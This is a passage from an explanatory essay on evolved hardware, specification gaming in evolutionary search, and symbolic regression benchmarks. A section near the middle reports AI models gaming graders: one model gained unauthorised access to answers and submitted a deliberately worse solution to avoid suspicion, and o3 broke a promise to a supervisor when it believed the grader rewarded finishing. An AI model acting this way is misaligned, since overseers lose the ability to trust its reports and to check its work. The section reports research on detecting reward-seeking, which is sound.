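The experiment is often retold, and some of its details have changed along the way. An online commenter, rkagerer, says the final circuit had 37 logic gates, but Thompson counted 32 cells. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) write in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* that it used 100 gates out of 24,000, but 100 is the number of cells available to the algorithm, and the chip had 4,096 cells. A reader's comment under Hackaday's *on not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) claims that a change of 1 degree upsets the circuit, but Thompson found that it worked perfectly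 over a range of 10 degrees.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, reports that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited the manufacturing peculiarities of one chip. In his 1997 paper, Thompson predicted trouble on a second chip but reported no test on one. When he and Layzell did try another chip of the same model, the circuit performed less well, a milder result than the complete failure the 2018 account might suggest.

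### A static circuit that responds to the length of a pulse

Thompson and Layzell published their fuller analysis in 1999. They thought some of the methods they needed were closer to neuroscience than to electronic engineering, because they had to disturb an unfamiliar system and observe what changed.

They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate and drew the corresponding diagram, which had several feedback loops and three parts, labelled A, B and C. The diagram showed that a high input breaks every loop in A and B. For example, if one input of an OR gate is 1, its output is 1 whatever the other input is, so a signal travelling round a loop through that gate goes no further. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, all the gates in A and B take fixed values, which they keep until the input goes low. Part C is a multiplexer that feeds its output back to itself, and during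 this time it normally holds the circuit's output steady.

The next step was to replace the tones with single pulses. After a 50-microsecond pulse the output goes or stays high, and after a 500-microsecond pulse it goes low. It reaches the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The length of the gap between pulses makes no difference if it is at least 200 nanoseconds.

The circuit appears to be inactive for nearly the whole pulse, but its output immediately afterwards depends on how long the pulse lasted. Thompson and Layzell therefore looked for activity they might have missed.

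| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Measure the chip's power consumption | It fell to its resting level during the pulse |
| Route internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time | No activity in any loop during the pulse, though some probes upset the circuit |
| Add a two-cell detector for pulses too short to see outside the chip | It detected nothing in any loop |
| Simulate the gates with many different delays and stray capacitances | The simulated circuit never did the task, and it also became static within tens of nanoseconds |
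| Rebuild the circuit from separate chips with similar relative delays | It did not work and showed no activity during a pulse |

The last two tests suggest that the behaviour depends on something in the FPGA's silicon beyond the logic diagram and the delays.

In the saved records of the run, Thompson and Layzell found the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length, while its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had the same logic diagram and differed only in details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell's function ignored. Such a mutation has no effect on the logic, but on the chip it enabled the circuit to distinguish the tones.

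### What they explained and what they did not

Part A of the final circuit behaves much like that ancestor. When the input goes low, A begins to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on how long the pulse was. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this step in detail and reproduced it in a simulation.

It also explained the disconnected cells. The step depends on precise delays in the signals from A to B and C, and all the disconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of these signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had a similar effect to clamping the cells.

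Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the length of a pulse sets the starting state of part A. Something in the chip has to change slowly while none of the gates are switching. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, including stray glitches and beats between fast oscillations. They also ruled out metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1 before it settles, and the slow warming of the chip by its own current. They guessed that some unintended capacitance, a part of the chip that happens to store charge, gains or loses charge during the pulse. If the charge drained with a time constant of 200 microseconds, 78% would remain after a 50-microsecond pulse and 8% after a 500-microsecond pulse, which could easily start A in two different states.

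Thompson's temperature measurements fit this guess fairly well. Leakage currents in silicon roughly double with every 10 °C, so a charge should drain a little more than twice as fast at 43 °C as at 31 °C. The same heating also more than doubled the upper edge of the changeover, from 4.5 kHz to above 10 kHz. The delays of ordinary gates change much less with temperature. This evidence is only circumstantial, since Thompson and Layzell never located the charge.

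Thompson and Layzell also wanted to know whether the circuit would keep working. A circuit with feedback loops can behave well for a long time and then suddenly change without any outside cause, which a 5-second test would not reveal. A partial explanation of the circuit helped answer this question. Each time the input goes high, it resets all the loops to the same state, so an error in the loops cannot build up over many cycles. They concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. Their argument has a gap, because some physical trace of the pulse's length survives the reset. Ageing of the chip could also alter the timing, as changes in temperature did.

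### Does the circuit have parts with functions?

People usually explain a machine by functional decomposition, which means dividing it into parts and giving each part a job. An alarm clock has one part that keeps time and another that makes a noise, so its owner could replace the bell with a buzzer without touching the clockwork. Thompson and Layzell argued that an evolved system may not divide up this way. Human designers divide a problem because they could not manage it whole, but an evolutionary algorithm tests only whole circuits, and keeping the parts separate brings no benefit. The question of what a certain cell is for may then have no answer. Thompson and Layzell proposed asking narrower questions about behaviour instead, such as whether a circuit can get stuck.

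Layzell (1998) gives a supporting example in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*. A crossover filter sends low notes to a loudspeaker's woofer and high notes to its tweeter. Engineers build it as two independent filters, but John Koza evolved one with many connections between the two halves.

Thompson's own circuit is a less clear case. He and Layzell did find parts with roles. Part A produces an oscillation that depends on the pulse, parts B and C interpret it, and the loop in C holds the answer. But the parts depend on how they are built. Unlike the alarm clock, whose bell can be changed, the tone circuit stopped working when its builders replaced the cells with equivalent gates on other chips. The three parts also influence one another immediately after a pulse.

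This entanglement probably did not keep the timing mechanism hidden, because Thompson and Layzell knew roughly where to look. Something sets the state of part A while the input is high, but they could not measure it inside the chip, and their simulator did not include it. Thompson also evolved an oscillator in a simulation of 100 gates with delays of about 1 nanosecond each, and it oscillated at only 4 kHz. Layzell reports that analysis revealed how it worked. Two fast oscillations at nearly the same rate drifted in and out of step. For example, oscillations at 50 MHz and 50.004 MHz fall into step 4,000 times a second. An engineer would probably not have designed it that way, but the mechanism was not hard to find when every signal could be inspected.

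Sekanina (2005), in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, makes the general claim that we do not understand how and why evolved systems compute. The oscillator is an exception, which suggests that understanding a circuit depends at least as much on access to its internal signals as on how it came about. Layzell reached a similar view of FPGAs, whose internal parts test equipment cannot reach, and built the evolvable motherboard from separate components partly for this reason.

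### Whether to restrict the search

One remedy would be to restrict the algorithm to circuits that follow the usual digital rules. The search space would be smaller but would still contain some circuits known to work, and engineers could analyse the winning circuit by standard methods.

Thompson, Harvey and Husbands objected that many of these rules exist because people need them. Designers divide a circuit into modules and synchronise it with a clock so that they can predict what it will do. This prediction is unnecessary when a search measures the real circuit. The rules may also remove the small steps by which evolution improves a circuit, so that it cannot reach some good designs. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) add that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits, some of which may be better.

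The tone circuit shows that an unrestricted search can find designs outside these regions, but it is weak evidence that such designs are better. Thompson thought a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, but he had no rival design to compare it with and admitted that "genius designers" might prove him wrong. He also set the restrictions himself, and acknowledged that the task would be trivial with a clock or a few outside components. The circuit's small size came with a working range of 10 degrees, which Layzell called small by conventional standards.

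An unrestricted circuit can come to depend on things outside itself. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an experiment meant to produce an oscillator. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the circuit instead acted as a radio, picking up the hum of a nearby computer and passing it to the oscilloscope. It would have stopped working if somebody had moved the computer. Searches that run in simulators similarly exploit errors in the simulation.

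Thompson proposed to leave the circuit's design unconstrained and vary the test conditions. He planned to score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that relied on one chip's quirks would score badly on the others. This resembles the worst-case scoring of the ST5 antenna. Whitley and colleagues report that he called his apparatus the "Evolvatron". Other researchers later evolved circuits that worked in several areas of a reprogrammable transistor chip, so some of this dependence can be removed while still evolving circuits on real hardware.

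### What became of evolvable hardware

Research on circuits like Thompson's nearly stopped soon after his experiments. Whitley and colleagues blame the loss of the chip. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, whose configuration format was public, and manufacturers moved to secret or encrypted formats, so researchers could no longer tell which bits did what. Others have blamed the long tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Both explanations are plausible. Even with the right chip, a two-week run for one small circuit would have discouraged many people.

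In 2015 Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser presented a reverse-engineered format for a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues used it to evolve an oscillator like one of Thompson's early circuits. They first loaded a simple hand-made oscillator into four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, so the chips clearly differed. They then copied their best evolved oscillator to three other chips. Two produced no output, and the third ran at about 30 kHz, completely different from the original frequency. On its original chip the circuit failed at 62 °C and recovered when the chip cooled. This circuit therefore fits the popular story that an evolved circuit fails on another chip.

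In *Evolving hardware by direct bitstream manipulation of a modern FPGA*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) repeated the tone experiment on an iCE40 and evolved a working discriminator. Evolution can therefore solve the task on a chip with a quite different internal structure, although the new circuit may not measure time the way the old one did. Their method reconfigured the chip more than 130 times as fast as earlier methods. In *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, the same group shortened the configuration files by up to 79%, which would save over 11 hours in an experiment with 250,000 reconfigurations, about as many as Thompson's.

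Other groups have evolved different kinds of hardware. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) proposed in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* that spacecraft electronics could evolve new configurations when heat disrupts the old ones. A circuit's dependence on temperature matters less if it can adapt again. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands made working circuits from networks of gold nanoparticles, which I-Connect007 describes as closer to natural networks such as the brain than to conventional electronics.

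Evolutionary algorithms are also a common way to make polymorphic gates, whose logical function changes with the conditions around them. Researchers were already making these gates and looking for uses for them when *Polymorphic Circuits* (2024) presented the first study of what causes this behaviour.

Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, written about 25 years after Thompson's paper, found no mainstream application for evolvable hardware. Some recent work still uses circuits without a clock. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) evolves the functions of cells in such circuits on a hobbyist board. The board's FPGA can change these functions directly, whereas researchers using earlier chips of this kind had to compile a new configuration each time, which took hours to days.

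Other projects restrict the search much more. The device in *Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024) reshapes electrical pulses and can retune itself while in use, but only by adjusting four parameters of a published formula. An engineer can look up what each parameter does. For example, l sets how long the pulse takes to rise and fall. In *VPR-Evolve* (2026), language-model agents evolve the software that arranges a circuit on an FPGA, without changing the circuit's logic. They can tailor that software to a single design, and they test every new version by running the full process of packing, placing and wiring the cells.

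## Evolved creatures and programs that met the score but not the intent

Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, but he could not fully explain how. Many other evolved solutions are fully understood but useless. Some score well because the fitness function is misspecified, meaning that it measures something slightly different from what the designer wants. Others exploit a bug in the simulator.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* contains many such cases. Its organisers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, used the field's mailing lists to ask for stories. They received 90 and published 32, with the researchers who submitted those as co-authors. Some of the 32 are successes that went beyond what anyone expected, and others resemble adaptations in nature.

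One well-documented case proves that a search can go wrong in a particular way. The collection cannot show how often this happens, because people volunteered their best stories, the organisers picked a "greatest hits" from them, and nobody counted the uneventful runs. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because papers usually report only the final, successful experiment, so most failures are never published. Lehman and his co-authors conclude that surprises are common, which is plausible, but estimating a rate would require something like the survey of practitioners they also suggest.

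### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved animated creatures made of connected blocks. Each creature's genotype described both its body and the neural circuit that moved its joints. Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds.

The early winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over. When a pole of height h tips over on its base, its centre moves sideways by h/2, so its average speed over ten seconds is

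(h/2)/10 = h/20

A 10-metre pole scores 0.5 metres per second by this estimate, and a 20-metre pole scores 1, without moving a joint. Some of the creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further. Selection could reach tall bodies in small steps because a slightly taller body scores slightly better, whereas a leg is little use until a circuit moves it at the right moments.

Anyone watching the simulation could see the trick. Sims made each creature use up the energy of its starting position before scoring began, so height alone no longer helped.

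Changing a score to close one loophole can leave another. Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Ordinary jumpers were about 15 cm tall and cleared about 7 cm, but some creatures now scored nearly ten times as well. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they had a heavy "head" on a long pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

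Sims also had trouble with the simulator itself. His first version used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each short time step. The errors are small for slow movements but add up for fast ones. For a weight swinging on a spring with angular frequency ω, each step of length Δt multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωΔt)²

With steps of 0.01 seconds and ω = 1, the weight gains about 1% in energy per second. If it swings ten times as fast, its energy grows by a factor of 2.7 per second. Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the simulator's errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. After he fixed this and a similar bug in collision handling, the search produced many legitimate ways of moving.

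Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes outtakes of creatures that cheated along with his video of the successful ones. He had warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug in a simulation, and Langdon quotes this warning in his bibliography of genetic programming.

### A sorting program that returned nothing

GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. Each candidate program's score depends on how many of the user's tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort lists of numbers. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

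An output a₁, a₂, …, a_n is in order if

a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ a_n

For the input 3, 1, 2, the correct output 1, 2, 3 meets this condition, but so do 1, 1, 1 and the single number 7. The empty list also meets it, since it has no numbers to be out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained exactly the numbers in the input, a requirement of sorting that no human programmer would need to be told.

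This trick is obvious to anyone who reads the program or looks at one output, and a test that compares the contents of the two lists would block it. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, told the story in a talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*.

In another experiment, the score measured the difference between a program's output and the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare, the test gave every candidate full marks. In a third project, the researchers limited each candidate's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. In all these cases, the researchers eventually obtained working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

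Program repair is an unusual case because researchers have counted the failures. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems and found that the overwhelming majority were incorrect. Most gave wrong outputs on the tests they had supposedly passed, and were counted as passing because the software that ran the tests had errors.

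GenProg's developers take a more favourable view of its importance. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that many of its design decisions mattered less than its role as an existence proof that a program could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. Both assessments can be right, because an existence proof needs only a few good patches. But the count is much more informative for a user who receives a single patch and needs to know how likely it is to be correct.

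### An aircraft brake that overflowed a number

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. Each aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted a quick, smooth stop, so the score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot.

Feldt's search produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers, although he had expected it to take many generations. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

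The simulator miscalculated the force on the hook. A number stored in a fixed amount of memory has a limited range. With 16 bits, for example, the largest whole number is 65,535, and adding 1 gives 0. The evolved software braked so violently that the force exceeded the simulator's range, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force means zero stress, so a landing that would have torn the aircraft apart received a perfect score.

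Low stress was the right goal, so the fix is to change the simulator instead, making it store larger numbers or reject any force outside its range. Feldt also saw a use for the failure and proposed using evolutionary search to find bugs in software. His work helped start the field of search-based software engineering.

A model can be accurate enough for any design a sensible person would try, but not for the designs a search produces. An evolved lens system scored twice as well as designs that earlier researchers had thought were probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next best-scoring arrangement broke a different physical law, and they gave up. Later searches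 have had similar problems. Some produced gravitational-wave detectors whose narrow resonances fell exactly on the tested frequencies, and others produced programs that used loopholes in their evaluators.

### Why people missed the faults and then understood them

These results look predictable once one knows the trick. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how easily one could have foreseen an event after learning that it happened. A fairer test of whether they were predictable is to list, before the search starts, every kind of program that would pass the sorting tests. The designer has to think of every loophole, since the search needs to find only one. Lehman and his co-authors say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about this but are still surprised when they start work on a new simulation.

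A high score could not reveal the fault, because the fault was in how the score was computed. The empty list, for example, passes the same tests as a correct sort. Feldt became suspicious because the search had finished too soon, and Krcah because the creatures had improved too much. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen noticed that evolving a controller for a simulated robot arm was taking five times as long as before. They watched the arm and found that its main motor was disabled. The controller was turning the whole robot by swinging its elbow away from the target and whipping it back.

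But a surprising score can prove correct when checked. Babak Hodjat's group evolved a set of rules for a multiplexer, the kind of switch found in Thompson's chip, and the winner had fewer rules than seemed possible. The group assumed the score was wrong, but when they tested the rules on every possible input, all the answers were correct. The set needed fewer rules because it also relied on the order in which the program evaluated them.

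In nearly all these cases, a video or a few lines of code could explain what had happened, partly because the simulators and programs were open to inspection, whereas Thompson could not measure the charge inside his chip. One exception is a bug in the Atari game *Q\*bert*. Researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to train a player, which completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves. The game then failed to move on to the next level, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed rapidly. The best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The researchers knew which moves caused this but not why.

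Explaining a trick is also easier than explaining the whole creature. Sims could explain why his tall creatures scored well, but he admitted that the evolved control circuits were often hard to analyse and might contain parts that did nothing.

One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a small fin on its back that looked carefully placed. Its ancestry explained the fin, which had begun as a large random block. Mutations in his program could shrink or move a part but never delete it, so when the block began to hinder swimming, selection favoured creatures in which it was smaller and out of the way. Someone who studied only the finished creature would probably have looked for a benefit that the fin never provided.

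### Robots that also worked outdoors

Designs from a simulator can work in the real world, as the ST5 antenna did. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent example, a set of walking robots that engineers at Northwestern University call metamachines. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

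Each robot consists of identical modules about half a metre long. A module is two rods joined by a sphere that holds a motor, a battery and a circuit board, and it has a single axis of rotation. Each module has 18 docking points, and two modules can join at any pair of these in three orientations, which gives 18 × 18 × 3 = 972 combinations. Yu and colleagues remove those in which the modules would collide and duplicates that only swap the two modules, which leaves 435. For five modules they estimate about 10^11 designs.

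Northwestern University's engineers designed their robots with Bayesian optimisation, although the university's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026) describes the search as evolution, in which the algorithm mutated designs and bred new ones. According to their paper, the engineers generated 500,000 random designs and trained a neural network to compress each one into eight numbers. The optimiser then repeatedly fitted a statistical model to the scores so far and used it to choose the next candidate. The search used no mutation or crossover, so it was not an evolutionary algorithm in the usual sense. It still selected bodies by their scores in a simulator, so it could have gone wrong in the same ways as Sims's search.

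Each candidate body learned to walk by reinforcement learning before it received its score. The main reward, for forward speed v in metres per second, was

exp[−(0.6 − v)²/0.15]

This equals 1 at the target speed of 0.6 and falls to 0.09 at 0 or 1.2, so a sudden lurch scored little. The program also ended the trial when a robot fell over and subtracted points when a sphere touched the floor, so Sims's falling creatures would have scored badly.

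Even so, standing still was a local optimum. A robot that didn't move got almost nothing for speed, but it earned the full reward for not turning and lost nothing for jerky movement. For the first 200,000 steps of training, the engineers halved the reward for not turning so that the robot would learn to walk first. They then restored the full reward for another 200,000 steps.

They also randomly varied the simulated mass, friction, motor strength and geometry, added noise to the sensors, and sometimes delayed commands. These changes make it harder for a design to depend on one exact setting, as do the random soldering errors in the ST5 score.

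The team built the best designs with three, four and five modules. The robots crossed gravel, grass, mud, sand, tree roots and uneven bricks without further training, and righted themselves when someone turned them over. These tests are good evidence that the designs did not depend on simulator bugs, since real ground doesn't reproduce a simulator's rounding errors. They are weaker evidence that the search found the best bodies, because the compressed code could not represent a four-legged robot that the engineers had designed by hand. After encoding and decoding, the robot had a longer spine and only one hind leg. The engineers used this hand-designed robot to develop a controller that copes with lost limbs, so the robot's resilience owes little to the automatic search.

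### Solutions that behave differently during a test

Watching a solution helps less if it behaves well only during tests. Charles Ofria encountered this with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and run faster if they perform certain computing tasks. He wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster, so his system measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent.

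Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the surviving programs stopped copying when they received those inputs. He changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment. The programs that spread next performed the tasks only some of the time, at random. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

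Large AI models can also learn to satisfy a score instead of the intention behind it, although their developers train them mainly by gradient descent. During reinforcement learning, the score comes from an automated grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model thus avoided the kind of suspiciously good score that had been Feldt's only warning.

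Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Usually the grader rewards what the developer wants, so a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

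They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
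|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. In tests of coding style, the model increasingly followed the grader over another authority when the two conflicted as training continued, though the trend was weak or uncertain in some environments. Its choices between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little, so it had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

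Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models that they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but for a model trained to please users, it slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to that model's incomplete training.

Sims could remove the advantage of falling over by changing when scoring began. Reward-seeking is harder to train away, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward still gets full marks after the scoring is corrected. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a wider range of training tasks would be enough to remove it.

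## Evolving formulas short enough to read

Symbolic regression is the clearest attempt to make an evolutionary search favour readable solutions. It looks for a formula that fits a table of measurements. Ordinary regression fixes the formula's shape in advance, such as a straight line, and adjusts only its numbers, whereas symbolic regression searches for the shape as well. Many symbolic regression programs use genetic programming.

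### Formulas as trees

Suppose a stone falls 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres in 1, 2 and 3 seconds. In the tree for a candidate formula, operations stand at the forks and numbers or variables at the tips. Here crossover replaces the branch t + 2 in the first parent with the branch t × t from the second:

```
  Parent 1          Parent 2          Child

     ×                 −                 ×
    / \               / \               / \
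  4.9   +            3   ×            4.9   ×
       / \              / \                / \
      t   2            t   t              t   t
```

The first parent, 4.9 × (t + 2), predicts 14.7, 19.6 and 24.5 metres, so it is right only at 2 seconds. The second parent is wrong every time. The child, 4.9 × t × t, fits all three measurements. The swap also produces a second child, 3 − (t + 2), which fits none of them.

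The usual measure of a formula's length is the number of nodes in its tree, which is five for the first child.

### Why formulas grow, and how to stop them

Bloat, the growth of evolved formulas without any gain in score, may have other causes besides the many long ways of writing any formula. One possible cause is that padding protects a formula from crossover. If 5 nodes matter and 15 do nothing, three in four random cuts fall in the useless part and leave the predictions unchanged. Nearly every cut damages a formula without padding, so padded formulas have more intact descendants. Another possible cause is selection against short formulas. Swapping branches between two parents leaves their total length unchanged but produces many tiny formulas that are too simple to fit the data. Selection removes these, so the survivors are longer than average. All three causes could operate at once.

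The simplest remedy is to charge for each node:

score = error + c × number of nodes

Suppose a formula's score is its error plus c times its number of nodes, and the lowest score wins. A 5-node formula has an error of 1.0 and a 9-node formula has an error of 0.7. If c is 0.1, they score 1.5 and 1.6, so the short one wins. If c is 0.05, they score 1.25 and 1.15, so the long one wins. The designer has to choose c without knowing how complicated the true formula is. Some programs avoid this choice by keeping the best formula at each length, which gives a Pareto front of error against length. The user can then look for the point beyond which extra nodes barely reduce the error.

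### Conservation laws from pendulum data

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson applied symbolic regression to motion-tracking data from oscillators and pendulums. They were looking for quantities that stay constant as a system moves, such as its energy. This goal has an obvious loophole, because the formula "7" is constant too. They therefore scored a formula by how well it predicted the way the variables change relative to one another. For a weight on a spring with position x and velocity v, any constant quantity f satisfies

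(∂f/∂x) · (dx/dt) + (∂f/∂v) · (dv/dt) = 0

where ∂f/∂x is the slope of f when only x changes. The measured rates of change therefore determine the ratio of the two slopes. The formula "7" has no slopes, so it predicts nothing.

Schmidt and Lipson reported that their algorithm had found energy formulas and other laws without any prior knowledge of physics, and *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) still describes the method that way. *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2012) disputes this claim.

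Their first objection is that the published score for larger systems can't tell formulas apart. For a pair of variables x and y, it uses slopes that include the indirect effect of the other variable:

slope in y = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x) · (dx/dy)

slope in x = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y) · (dy/dx)

Multiplying the second line by dx/dy gives the first, so the ratio of the slopes equals dx/dy, the measured value, for any f. Schmidt and Lipson had done this calculation for the energy of a double pendulum and taken the match as confirmation, but any formula would have matched.

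Hillar and Sommer concluded that the 2009 experiments had probably used ordinary slopes instead. Their second objection is that such a score has physics built into it. With one choice of sign, its condition follows from Hamilton's equations of motion, and with the other it amounts to Newton's second law for simple systems. This would explain why the search found the double pendulum's energy but not its Lagrangian, a related quantity that fits neither condition.

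The second objection is weaker for a single spring, where the condition requires only that f be constant. In a double pendulum, a quantity can stay constant because a gain from one arm's motion offsets a loss from the other's. A score that requires the changes to cancel within one arm therefore tests for more than constancy, and that extra requirement comes from physics. The journal *Science* rejected the comment. If Hillar and Sommer are right, the search still found correct formulas, but part of the knowledge came from the people who wrote the score.

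### How PySR searches

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a free program that has become a standard tool for this work. It evolves several populations side by side. In a typical step, it draws 12 formulas at random, usually picks the best, and mutates a copy by changing a number, replacing an operation, or adding or deleting a branch. Only about one step in a hundred uses crossover. The new formula replaces the oldest in the population instead of the worst, which makes it harder for an early success to fill the population as it did on the royal road.

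After many such steps, PySR simplifies the formulas and tunes their numbers by local search. Without the tuning, a formula with the right shape but the wrong numbers could score badly and disappear. PySR simplifies only occasionally because a useless piece can mutate into a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but one mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y.

PySR penalises a formula more when many recent formulas have the same length. If many have nine nodes, for example, a nine-node formula must be more accurate to be selected. This spreads the search over short and long formulas. The program reports the best formula it has found at each length.

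Cranmer tested six programs on nine laws that scientists had first found from data, using the original measurements where they were easily available. Each program had five runs of up to an hour per law. PySR found seven of the laws in every run, for 35 successes out of 45. The runner-up, which uses reinforcement learning, had 22. No program found Planck's law for the radiation of hot objects or Rydberg's formula for the light emitted by hydrogen. Cranmer wrote PySR, designed the test, and judged by eye whether the law appeared anywhere in a program's list of formulas.

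A larger test gave a much less favourable result. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, ran 25 methods 30 times each on 12 scientific data sets, which included the same nine laws. Only one method recovered a law, Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and their pulsation period. Part of the difference may arise because Aldeia and colleagues shifted and rescaled every variable, which turns a short law such as Kepler's into a longer formula with extra constants.

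### Tests that exclude memorised formulas

*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) kept 1,000 formulas secret and released only data points, because developers can tune a program to well-known test formulas. A program succeeded if its formula differed from the true one by at most a constant factor or an added constant. With default settings, PySR recovered 29% of the formulas, gplearn, a basic genetic programming system, recovered 5%, and the other three programs recovered none. On a public set of physics formulas, PySR found nearly all those with one to three operations but almost none with more than 13.

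Language models create a further difficulty because they may have read the formula during training. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model's error on textbook formulas dropped suddenly within its first few attempts, which suggested it was recalling them. They therefore wrote 239 less familiar problems. In 111, they rearranged a known formula to solve for a different variable. In the other 128, they combined familiar terms with invented ones, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴) in the rate of a chemical reaction.

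The best method found the correct form of 31.5% of the rearranged formulas. On the invented ones, the best scores were 28% in materials science, 25% in biology, 11% in chemistry and 10% in physics. The language models in these tests were small or old by 2026 standards. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports single-digit percentages for correct form on this benchmark.

Numerical accuracy has improved faster. In *A-SR*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one language model four roles, including proposing formulas and simplifying them. As a result, the share of the invented problems predicted to within 1% rose from 25.8% to 48.3%, but a formula can pass that test without having the correct form.

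*How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga, 2026) used a then unpublished formula as a test. The formula gives how strongly waves on deep water interact. For five waves, it adds and subtracts eight terms, most of which contribute only at certain frequencies, and for seven waves it has 32 terms. PySR, Operon, gplearn and two searches assisted by language models all failed to find the formula.

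The researchers also gave the problem to AI agents, which could request exact values at any frequency. In 15 of 18 runs, an agent found a formula that was correct for some range of frequencies. Only four runs produced the complete formula, all after a truthful hint that different ranges need different formulas. Two teams of three agents later found it without the hint but used more computing.

The agents had an advantage because they could look for cases where their formula failed. The regression programs minimised average error over a fixed table, and leaving out a term that rarely matters barely changes that average.

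### Networks that evolve separate parts

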